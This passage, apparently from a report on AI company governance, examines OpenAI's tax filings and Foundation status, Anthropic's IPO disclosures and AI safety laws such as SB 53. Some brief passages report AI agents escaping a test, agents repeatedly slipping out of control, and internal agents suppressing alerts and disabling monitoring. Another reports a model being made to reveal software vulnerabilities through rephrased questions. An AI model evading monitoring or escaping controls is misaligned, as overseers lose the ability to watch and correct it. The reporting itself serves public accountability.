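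Altman's reported pay was $65,638, plus about $48,000 in other compensation. Such figures can leave out most of what an insider stands to gain. OpenAI disclosed that three of the people listed received profits interests, which are rights to a share of a company's future gains. These had a liquidation value of $0 when granted, which doesn't show what they were later worth.

The answers about governance are mostly ticked boxes, which can reveal little about what an organisation does. For example, the IRS asks charities with for-profit ventures whether they followed a written policy or procedure to protect their tax exemption. OpenAI answered yes, but explained in a note at the back that it had no written policy for its for-profit subsidiaries. It said it had taken "extensive steps", including keeping control of them and requiring them to put the charitable purpose ahead of profit. The mismatch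 may be a slip, and the steps matter more than the paperwork, but outsiders have only OpenAI's description of its policies and the steps it took.

### How the mission lost the word "safely"

In its return for 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity", and added that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, OpenAI left out both "safely" and the words about financial return, and said its mission was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

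Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the change while reading the return. In an article published by The Fletcher School, he wrote that it came as OpenAI was becoming a business increasingly focused on profit and facing several lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by its products. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed "all safety language" from its mission statement.

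OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the one-sentence mission statement on its tax return, but further down the same page it said it had formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) because of the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity". OpenAI had already used nearly the same words as the shorter mission in the OpenAI Charter in 2018. The mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation binds OpenAI's directors, while the description on a tax return does not, and the restructuring left the mission in the certificate unchanged.

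The change is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's legal duties on safety shrank. It is somewhat better evidence of what OpenAI wanted to emphasise, since OpenAI could have left the sentence as it was.

The other deletion, of the phrase describing OpenAI as unconstrained by a need for financial return, has had less attention but may be more informative. By the time Altman signed the tax filing, OpenAI Group's directors had a legal duty to weigh stockholders' financial interests on most subjects, so OpenAI could hardly still describe the whole enterprise that way. Removing the phrase made the filing more accurate, but it also showed how far OpenAI had moved from its original promise.

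### The company behind the charity

A charity lists its related organisations on Schedule R. OpenAI named 13, including OpenAI GP LLC, through which the nonprofit controlled the business, and subsidiaries in Ireland, Japan, Singapore and elsewhere. It left blank the columns for the nonprofit's percentage ownership of each organisation and its share of each one's income and assets. It explained that the nonprofit had "a small investment interest" and a right to any profits above investors' caps, and had been allocated no income or loss in 2024.

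A reader can therefore work out how OpenAI's companies are connected, but not what any of them earned, lost or spent. Completed columns would not have revealed much about safety either, because the form has no line for when the company released a model, what its testers found, or whether the SSC objected.

OpenAI's description of the company reads more like publicity. OpenAI listed the video generator Sora and the free release of its o1-mini model alongside grants among the charity's accomplishments for the year. Including them is defensible because the nonprofit controlled the company, which had to pursue the nonprofit's mission. But the $7.7 million in spending reported beside those accomplishments was nearly all grants and excluded the company's costs.

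The restructuring made the Foundation's stake visible, but it did not make the company's accounts public. A charity that owns shares in a company reports the value of those shares, while the accounts stay private until the company sells securities to the public or chooses to publish them.

### Public charity or private foundation

Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, a tax-exempt organisation with broad public support or certain kinds of public function. It resembles a private foundation because it has one very large shareholding and few recent donors, and some commentators speculated after the restructuring that it had become one.

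The test the nonprofit used in its 2024 return measures where its support came from over five years, not what it owns. From 2020 to 2024, it received $8.9 million in total support, of which $7.7 million was gifts that counted as public support. The public share was 86.75%, above the one third needed to pass.

Dividends and interest count towards total support but not public support. Increases in the value of shares and gains from selling them count towards neither. A very large stake in a company that pays no dividends therefore doesn't lower the Foundation's ratio of public to total support.

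On the 2020–2024 figures, about $14 million of additional investment income over the five years would have cut the OpenAI Foundation's public support score to one third. That is about 0.01% of the Foundation's $140.2 billion of equity, so even a tiny dividend could have this effect. A charity that falls below one third can still qualify with as little as 10% if it shows other signs of public support, and the Foundation could also raise more gifts. But if OpenAI Group starts paying substantial dividends, the Foundation may struggle to remain a public charity under this test.

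Losing public charity status would threaten the Foundation's control of OpenAI Group, because a private foundation and its insiders together may hold no more than 20% of a business's voting stock, or 35% if outsiders have effective control. The Treasury normally measures voting stock by its power to elect directors. The Foundation's Class N shares elect all of OpenAI Group's directors, so they would probably count as 100% of the voting stock even if the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares.

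The Foundation would have one promising argument, that OpenAI's business is functionally related to the Foundation's charitable purpose and therefore exempt from the limit. OpenAI has always maintained that it pursues its mission by developing AGI, but the argument would be harder to make for a company that also sells subscriptions and has stockholders expecting a profit. If the argument failed, the Foundation would have to give up control or face heavy taxes.

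Private foundations also face a near-total ban on financial dealings with their insiders, even at a fair price. Public charities can make such deals as long as the insiders don't receive more than fair value.

### One billion dollars or ten

Private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of the value of their investments each year, and reasonable administrative costs count towards that total. Public charities such as the OpenAI Foundation have no minimum payout.

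*Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), published in March, said the foundation was beginning to use its new wealth and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain compared this with the foundation's stake in OpenAI, worth roughly $200 billion.

| | Amount | Share of a $200 billion stake |
|---|---|---|
| Planned spending over a year | At least $1 billion | 0.5% |
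| What a 5% rule would require | $10 billion | 5% |

A 5% payout would still be about $8.4 billion if it were based on the $167 billion from the 2025 return instead. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, but it had owned the new shares for only the last two months of that year. By early December 2026, according to IT之家, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It has therefore kept roughly to its plan if approved grants count as spending, though a payout rule generally counts money actually paid out.

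The comparison is a little unfair to the Foundation. A private foundation has until the end of the following year to make its required payout, so under the 5% rule the amount for 2026 would not be due until December 2027. OpenAI Group's shares are also harder to sell than listed ones. Selling $10 billion of them in a year would reduce the Foundation's holding from about 22.3% of the company to 21.2%, slightly weakening its control. Its small, new staff could waste a lot of money if they tried to give away $10 billion in a year.

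Not For Private Gain calls the pace surprising given what OpenAI's leaders expect from AI. Altman told an interviewer in August that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, money for coping with AI's risks is worth far more now than in ten years. The argument is weaker for the Foundation's work on curing diseases, where a larger sum later might do more good than a smaller one now. The Foundation's other announced priorities are jobs and the economy, "AI resilience" and support for communities. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience work.

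A payout figure also doesn't show whether the money pays for things the company would have bought anyway. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also took part, and Not For Private Gain observes that the companies appeared to be paying from their business budgets. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved stockholders money.

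The campaigners raise the same problem, on a much larger scale, about OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI has not clarified whether its own stake would come from new shares or from existing ones, such as the Foundation's. All stockholders would share the cost of new shares in proportion to their holdings, but if the Foundation gave up its own shares, the charity would bear the whole cost. It would eventually have to report a transfer of that size in its Form 990, though possibly more than a year later.

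### The documents OpenAI stopped handing out

For years OpenAI told the IRS that members of the public could get copies of its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements on request. Wired requested these documents in December 2023, a few weeks after the board had dismissed and reinstated Altman. It reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had said its policy had changed and had provided only a limited financial statement. A spokesperson said OpenAI followed industry standards, which since 2022 had meant not distributing additional internal documents.

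OpenAI has kept to the new policy. In the 2024 return, OpenAI answered the question about how it made these documents available with "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

It was entitled to do this, because federal tax law requires charities to publish their returns and exemption applications but lets them decide whether to share their current bylaws and conflict-of-interest policies. Anyone can buy a copy of the Foundation's certificate of incorporation from Delaware, so the public mainly loses access to the bylaws and conflict-of-interest policy, which would show, for example, when a director with a personal interest must leave the room. OpenAI's comparison with industry standards is also odd, because the charity had promised to be more open than the rest of its industry.

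### Why no return showed Altman's investments

The conflict-of-interest policy matters because Altman has more than $2 billion invested in companies that deal with OpenAI. That total became public through litigation, not a tax return. Schedule L covers a charity's dealings with its directors, officers, founders and large donors, so it is the obvious place to look for such interests. For 2024, however, OpenAI answered "No" to every question that would have required it to complete the schedule.

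Those answers could all be correct. Schedule L generally covers deals to which the charity itself is a party, and OpenAI's large commercial contracts belong to the company. Even if the nonprofit had signed them, the other business would count as an insider's only if people on the IRS's list owned more than 35% of it. If Altman owned a third of a supplier, the nonprofit could buy from it without reporting the purchase on this part of the form, even if his stake were worth billions.

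California's annual registration form has a wider question about the charity's dealings with any business in which a director has any financial interest, but it too covers only the charity's own transactions. No routine charity filing required OpenAI to publish a list of Altman's holdings.

As a narrow exception, a charity must report any "excess benefit transaction", in which an insider receives more than fair value. The tax rules can count benefits that pass through a company the charity controls, so if OpenAI's company had overpaid an Altman business, the nonprofit might have had to report it. OpenAI reported no such transactions for 2024. A fairly priced contract would not qualify, however large, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the price was fair.

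The IRS also asks whether any directors or officers have a business relationship with each other, and OpenAI again answered no. A director's company can be one of OpenAI's biggest customers without creating such a relationship. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Not For Private Gain had to gather these connections from other public sources.

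OpenAI said in the return that its directors and officers must disclose potential conflicts and complete a form every year, and that an audit committee made up only of independent directors oversees the conflict-of-interest policy. Outsiders can't check how the committee handled Altman's investments, because the disclosure forms are private and OpenAI no longer hands out the policy. The process may still work well, and the committee may have known about all of his investments long before the public did.

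## What a stock-market listing and AI safety laws add

Sam Altman's investments did not appear in OpenAI's tax returns because a charity generally has to report only its own dealings with insiders. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose much more, whether it is a PBC or an ordinary corporation. Anthropic came under that law in 2026, and OpenAI Group will follow if it lists in 2027. Both companies also have duties under AI safety laws. Those laws apply based on the models a company trains, not its legal form, so they also cover Google and xAI.

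### What a listed company must disclose

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its owners and managers, and the risks to investors. An independent auditor checks the annual accounts. The SEC's staff read drafts and ask for changes, but they don't vouch for the result. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus that the SEC had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

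Companies can do much of the preparation for a stock-market listing in private. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. It published the prospectus on 26 October, 24 days before its shares began trading.

A listed company reports every quarter and publishes audited accounts every year. An event in January that matters to investors should therefore appear by mid-May, whereas a charity can wait more than 22 months to report it on its Form 990. A listed company must also announce certain events, including a director's departure, within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director has written about it.

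Under these rules, if the trustees of Anthropic's trust removed a director, outsiders would learn of it within about a week, though not necessarily why. A director who quit because the company had ignored a safety warning could put the reason on the public record.

Before its annual meeting, a listed company sends stockholders a proxy statement that lists the matters up for a vote and the candidates for the board. The statement must disclose the pay of the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executives. It must also list the company's dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director, executive, large stockholder or one of their close relatives has a material interest.

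That last rule would have required disclosure of some dealings at OpenAI that Form 990 left out. Suppose Altman owned 20% of a supplier that signed a $500 million contract with OpenAI Group. The charity could leave the contract out of its return, but a listed OpenAI Group would have to disclose it. However, the rule generally doesn't count stakes in another business if the company's directors and executives together own less than 10% of it. If OpenAI's directors and executives together owned less than 10% of the chip company Cerebras, the rule might not cover Cerebras's $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

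Investors can enforce these duties much more easily than the benefit statement. Someone who buys a single share in the offering can sue if the prospectus contains a material falsehood. The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the annual and quarterly reports, and can go to prison for certifying one they know to be false.

### What Anthropic's filings brought into the open

Anthropic kept the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust private for three years before publishing it with its prospectus. PBC law would have let it keep the agreement private indefinitely. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, highlighted the terms on who can enforce it. To sue, an outside investor or group must have held at least 10% of the voting power for a year, not counting the founders' Class F share or any shares the trustees own, and must keep that stake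 until the case ends. Investors who bought on the first day of trading cannot qualify before November 2027.

Almost no outside investor can meet the 10% threshold for enforcing the trust agreement in court. Anthropic has about 17 billion shares. If half of them carry votes, a 10% stake would cost about $70 billion at the offering price. By comparison, a stockholder needs only $2 million of stock to sue the directors over the balancing duty. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can enforce the trust agreement without meeting the threshold, so the founders can take the trustees to court.

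The filings also describe how Anthropic decides whether to release a model. A team analyses each new model for abilities that could help someone carry out cyberattacks, and the company then decides case by case whether to release, restrict or withhold it. Under the separate Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

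The policy makes one exception. If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its model adds little to the risks that other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a direct say that doesn't depend on replacing directors, but Anthropic can change the policy more easily than its charter. Sharma also asks who would make sure that managers obtained the approvals before going ahead.

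The listing also made executive pay public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* that Dario Amodei earned $18 million in 2025 and Daniela Amodei $16.4 million, mostly in stock and options. Their salaries doubled to $1.4 million each in July 2026, and the board promised them more shares, some tied to the listing. The founders' pay is small compared with the shares they already own. At the offering price, Dario Amodei's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so a 1% rise in the share price would increase their value by roughly 11 times his 2025 pay.

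The contracts filed with the prospectus show which companies Anthropic depends on. According to Rijo, the chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic is in breach. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Employees lose their Class E voting stock if they leave for a competitor.

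Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, according to the draft prospectus described in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from an amended version that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed $895.4 billion to computing power. Anyone judging whether Anthropic could afford to delay a model needs these figures, but a PBC can leave all of them out of its benefit statement.

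### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and requires independent directors to set executives' pay and choose candidates for the board. A "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from these rules. It must still have an independent audit committee, and must tell investors that it is using the exemption.

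Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust has power over the board, according to the Reuters report published by KSL. The exemption let Daniela Amodei, a founder who also chairs the board, join the nominating committee that can reject the trust's candidate for the seventh seat.

Investors lose a guarantee of director independence, but this may not change much in practice. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Amodeis were the only executives on its board, so most of the directors might have met Nasdaq's test of independence anyway. The exception is the nominating committee, which could not normally include an executive and which matters more at Anthropic than at most companies.

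OpenAI Group could claim the same exemption if it listed, because the Foundation appoints all its directors. Its agreement with California would still require most of them to be independent, under a standard the board itself applies.

### What investors need to know, and what they don't

Securities law is meant to protect people who buy and sell shares. It mainly requires companies to disclose information that a reasonable investor would consider important, which lawyers call material. For events that might happen, courts consider both how likely they are and how much they would affect the company. Harm to other people counts only if the company is likely to suffer for it, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

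In the earlier example of a model that might help criminals attack hospitals, the 5% risk of disaster had an expected cost of $0.5 billion for stockholders and $2 billion for everyone else. A prospectus has to warn investors about the cost to stockholders but not the cost to everyone else.

The materiality test also makes a company more likely to have to disclose a cautious decision than a reckless one. If Anthropic delayed a major model and lost a lot of revenue, it would have to explain the shortfall in its next quarterly report. But it might not have to disclose that its chief executive had overruled the safety team to launch on time, because revenue would be as expected.

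Companies can black out parts of their contracts that are confidential and not material to investors. Anthropic used this rule to withhold the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, along with chip prices and other terms. The targets may make little difference to the value of a share, but they would be very useful to anyone assessing how much pressure Anthropic's managers would face if a model needed six more months of testing.

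Writing for investors may discourage frankness about safety, since a company selling $81 billion of stock has an obvious reason to reassure buyers. After reading the prospectus closely, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The prospectus mentions the risk that AI could wipe out humanity only briefly. Other investors and regulators may interpret the same warnings differently.

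Stavros Gadinis is more optimistic. He told Ortutay that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. He argued that many people will question a listed company, and that it will answer partly because the law requires it to and partly because it wants investors' trust.

There is some support for this. Anthropic added text about AI safety when it amended its prospectus in early November, although the SEC's staff may have asked for it. Investors also have financial reasons to ask some of the right questions. Sharma wants them to find out who can stop a launch, whether the company could afford a 90-day delay, and what happens to managers who bypass a safeguard. A bank's analyst might ask all three questions because the answers affect the revenue forecast.

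Gadinis is probably right that outsiders will learn more. But they will learn most where safety and the share price are connected, and an answer given to please investors is not necessarily binding. Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, and critics have since accused it of abandoning the motto.

### Safety laws that apply to every large developer

Legislators have begun to require disclosures meant to protect the public rather than investors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the most computationally demanding models and, as Fortune (2026) reported, have annual revenue of $500 million or more.

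Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a serious cyberattack on its own or evades human control. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework.

The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The public doesn't see these reports, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

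SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Short of an actual catastrophe, losing control of a model counts if it kills or injures someone. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report many of the 80 or more times it lost control of agents during testing. It told the state about them while the attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face attack. The investigation gave the state stronger powers to demand information. The California Attorney General's Office served a subpoena in September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*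 (2026). In October, as Boone reported, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which looks closer to what SB 53 covers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar revenue threshold. Large developers must register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. California usually allows 15 days for such reports. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

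Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and has broadly similar requirements for large developers. From 2028 it will also require them to have an independent audit every year, which no other state requires. An auditor with access to internal records could find problems that a company's own published assessments leave out, if the auditor knows enough about AI and doesn't depend on the company for future work.

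The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The strictest duties cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

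Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, but they give most of their safety documentation to the Commission privately. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a whole year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

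### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

On 14 September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that the dispute is about a promise OpenAI made in its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of these dangers, and to take the safety measures for that tier.

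OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the safety reports published with these models gave a tier for any of the four dangers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to "follow through".

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. It said the newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how its existing practices fit particular regulations. That document uses the EU's term "systemic risk", which suggests that OpenAI wrote it with more than one law in mind.

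This reply is reasonable for hacking, since a reader of the Astra report could see that OpenAI had assessed the danger as severe. It is much weaker for loss of control because, as The Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that danger, so the older work can't replace the missing tier. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks, so assigning tiers privately would not be enough. The omission is also hard to excuse as a technicality, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test two months earlier.

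The group had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released without certain extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that both posed a high hacking risk and could work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not work that way. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote in a post on X, quoted by Fortune, that the wording did not look ambiguous.

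These two disputes expose a weakness in SB 53. Because the state holds companies to what they write in their own frameworks, a company takes a greater legal risk by making precise promises than by making vague ones. Delaware's benefit statement has a related flaw, since the board chooses its own standards. SB 53 is still the stronger rule, because a company has to publish its framework and the attorney general can sue if the company doesn't follow it.

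The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation. Three violations would cost OpenAI no more than $3 million, or about 0.0025% of the $122 billion it raised in March. A public finding that it had broken a safety law might hurt it more, by reducing customers' and investors' trust. Only the attorney general can sue under the law. Attorney General Bonta's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies, but the head of the complaint cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53. OpenAI has itself argued that the rules should go beyond reporting, as Fortune noted in August.

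### Six kinds of disclosure compared

If a chief executive overrules the safety team and releases a model on schedule, none of the disclosure rules in the table expressly requires the company to tell the public. Information about pay and dealings with insiders is easier to find, because investors and tax officials have long had reasons to ask about money.

| Disclosure | Audience | Frequency | Outside check | Penalty | Executive pay? | Insider dealings? | Safety override? | Change of mission? |
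|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware benefit statement | Stockholders | Every two years | None required | None specified | No | No | Only if the board chooses | Only if the board chooses |
| Model-law report | Stockholders and the public | Yearly | Third-party standard, but no audit | Court order; some states can end the company's status | Directors' fees only, which the public version may omit | Only links to the standard-setter | Perhaps, if it hindered the public benefit | Probably |
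| B Corp profile | The public | Five-year certificate, with a check after three years | B Lab's assessment | Loss of the certificate | No | No | No | Not reliably |
| Form 990 | The IRS and the public | Yearly | Possible IRS audit | Fines; loss of tax exemption after three missed years | Yes | Yes, but mostly the charity's own | No | Yes |
| Securities filings | Investors and the public | Quarterly and yearly, plus major events | Auditor for the annual accounts; SEC review | Investor lawsuits, SEC penalties and possible prison | Yes | Yes, above $120,000, with exceptions | Only if material, or if a director resigns over it | Yes, if the charter changes |
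| AI safety laws | Regulators and the public | At releases and after incidents, plus periodic reports | Regulators; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3% of revenue in the EU | No | No | Sometimes, through risk assessments or incident reports | No |

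## Whether these structures can withstand the pull of profit

Under disclosure rules, outsiders mostly learn about a safety decision after the company has made it. The decision itself depends largely on who has power over the directors. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Tallarita (2023) concluded from OpenAI's November 2023 crisis that even creative structures will "struggle to tame the profit motive".

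### Why a mission might give way

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales named this worry "amoral drift", with listed companies that have thousands of small stockholders in mind. Suppose such a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to raise profits by dumping waste in a river offers $110. Someone with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might be willing to give up that money to save the river, but her shares won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so she sells, and the other stockholders reason the same way. Managers who see this coming may start dumping the waste themselves to keep the bidder away.

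*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adapts the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private at the time and did not have many small stockholders. It attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company cannot do without.

Employees on a fixed salary have a reason to be cautious, because they may lose their jobs if a reckless company collapses. But caution can cost them money if they also own shares. If an engineer earns $400,000 a year and holds $4 million in shares, a delay that lowers the share price by 10% costs her the equivalent of a year's salary. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, outside investors began pulling out of a deal to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Three months after his return, employees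 could sell at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

Suppliers can have a similar hold. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

Tallarita's work and the Harvard chapter together support an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Directors respond to people who can replace them, sue them, pay them or abandon them.
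2. At an AI company, investors, employees and the biggest suppliers and customers hold most of that power in practice.
3. The people meant to guard the mission lack the information or the means to resist.
4. The mission therefore gives way when keeping it becomes expensive.

### Shares that investors cannot outvote

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely removed investors' power to replace directors. No one can take control of Anthropic by buying shares on the stock market while the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Hart and Zingales suggested unequal voting rights and foundation-style boards as defences against drift. Lawsuits are also a weak threat, because PBC law protects directors who balance the required interests in good faith.

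Investors who can't vote can still refuse to buy a company's stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that PBC status could lead some investors to value Anthropic's stock at a discount. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

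Anthropic's listing is evidence against this fear. Investors bought a record $81 billion of stock knowing they could not outvote the founders. But demand for AI shares was very high at the time, and Anthropic has committed to spending far more on computing power than it raised. A company that has to keep raising money from investors has to consider their views, even if they don't elect its board.

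DeepMind's history shows how much harder it is to obtain legal independence after selling the company. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that its founders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google had paid for DeepMind's research, and Google's parent, Alphabet, had written off about £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021. Two years later, Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group.

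In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who now runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI, so Hassabis may have changed his mind. But if DeepMind had become independent, Google could not have made that decision for it. OpenAI and Anthropic had a better bargaining position because they set up special control rights before they needed the most money.

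### Founders who want the mission

Founders often hold more power than investors and staff, and if they care about the mission, their control protects it from everyone else. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Dario Amodei said at Anthropic's stock-market debut that the company had been built with an "obsession with safety and public benefit". Anyone could say this, so testing the claim requires looking at decisions that seemed expensive when he made them.

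Anthropic made such a decision early in 2026, when it refused to lift its limits on how the American military could use Claude. In response, the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it has rarely used against American companies, and barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude. Anthropic risked losing a powerful customer and the business of many others.

The stand may have cost Anthropic much less than seemed likely. The newsletter essay *AI, at a Crossroads* argues that the ban may have hurt the Pentagon more than Anthropic, because contractors depended on Claude. The head of Palantir, one of the largest contractors, confirmed in March that the company would keep using the model. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will take a commercial risk for a principle, but weaker evidence about what they would do if the losses were large and lasting.

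There is also evidence that these structures may not withstand the pull of profit. Fried and his co-author cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had relaxed a safety policy. The company had previously paused work on a model that might be dangerous, but would no longer do so if a competitor had released one that was as good or better.

A board with no interest in profit might have made the same change, even though it looks like drift. If a competitor's equally dangerous model is already on sale, pausing alone may badly harm Anthropic without making anyone safer. Competition therefore weakens a mission even where investors have no power over the board. It also makes drift hard to identify, because a director who has lost interest in safety can give the same reason for going ahead as one who has thought hard about it.

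Elon Musk's xAI shows that a company can drop the legal form when its founder does not want to keep it. Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from state records, that the company had given up that status by 9 May 2024, three months before Musk filed his federal lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. As far as is publicly known, no trust or charity had a right to object to the change.

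xAI announced a $6 billion fundraising later the same month. The timing fits the theory that investors prefer ordinary companies, but no public evidence shows that they asked for the change. Musk may have wanted it anyway.

Large investors have considerable power over these companies, but they don't always use it to push towards recklessness. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic by June 2026, and Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the latest quarter. Yet Amazon reportedly prompted the federal order that month that forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. Amazon's researchers had found that they could get one of them, Fable, to reveal software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. Amazon sells cloud services to companies that would suffer from attacks on such vulnerabilities, so safety may also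 have been in its commercial interest.

### Guards who cannot see, and the officials behind them

The hardest criticism to answer is that the people responsible for protecting the mission lack information and resources. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has no known staff of its own, and Anthropic's trustees rely on the company for information. Stokel-Walker adds that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The SSC can intervene, but it needs enough information to judge that decision.

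*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that OpenAI's old board was also so removed from the company's daily operations that it may have misjudged how staff and Microsoft would react to Altman's dismissal. A board overseeing an AI company may need to understand the staff's loyalties as well as the model's dangers.

OpenAI has improved matters slightly by letting Paul Christiano, who sits only on the Foundation's board, attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Both directors who serve only on the Foundation's board can now hear what the company's directors hear.

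Attorneys general can make up for some of the weakness in other safeguards against profit pressure, since they can subpoena documents and go to court. Tallarita (2024) doubted that such busy, understaffed offices would do this well. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have done better with OpenAI than Tallarita expected. Their pressure probably helped persuade OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and California has since sued both the nonprofit and the for-profit company.

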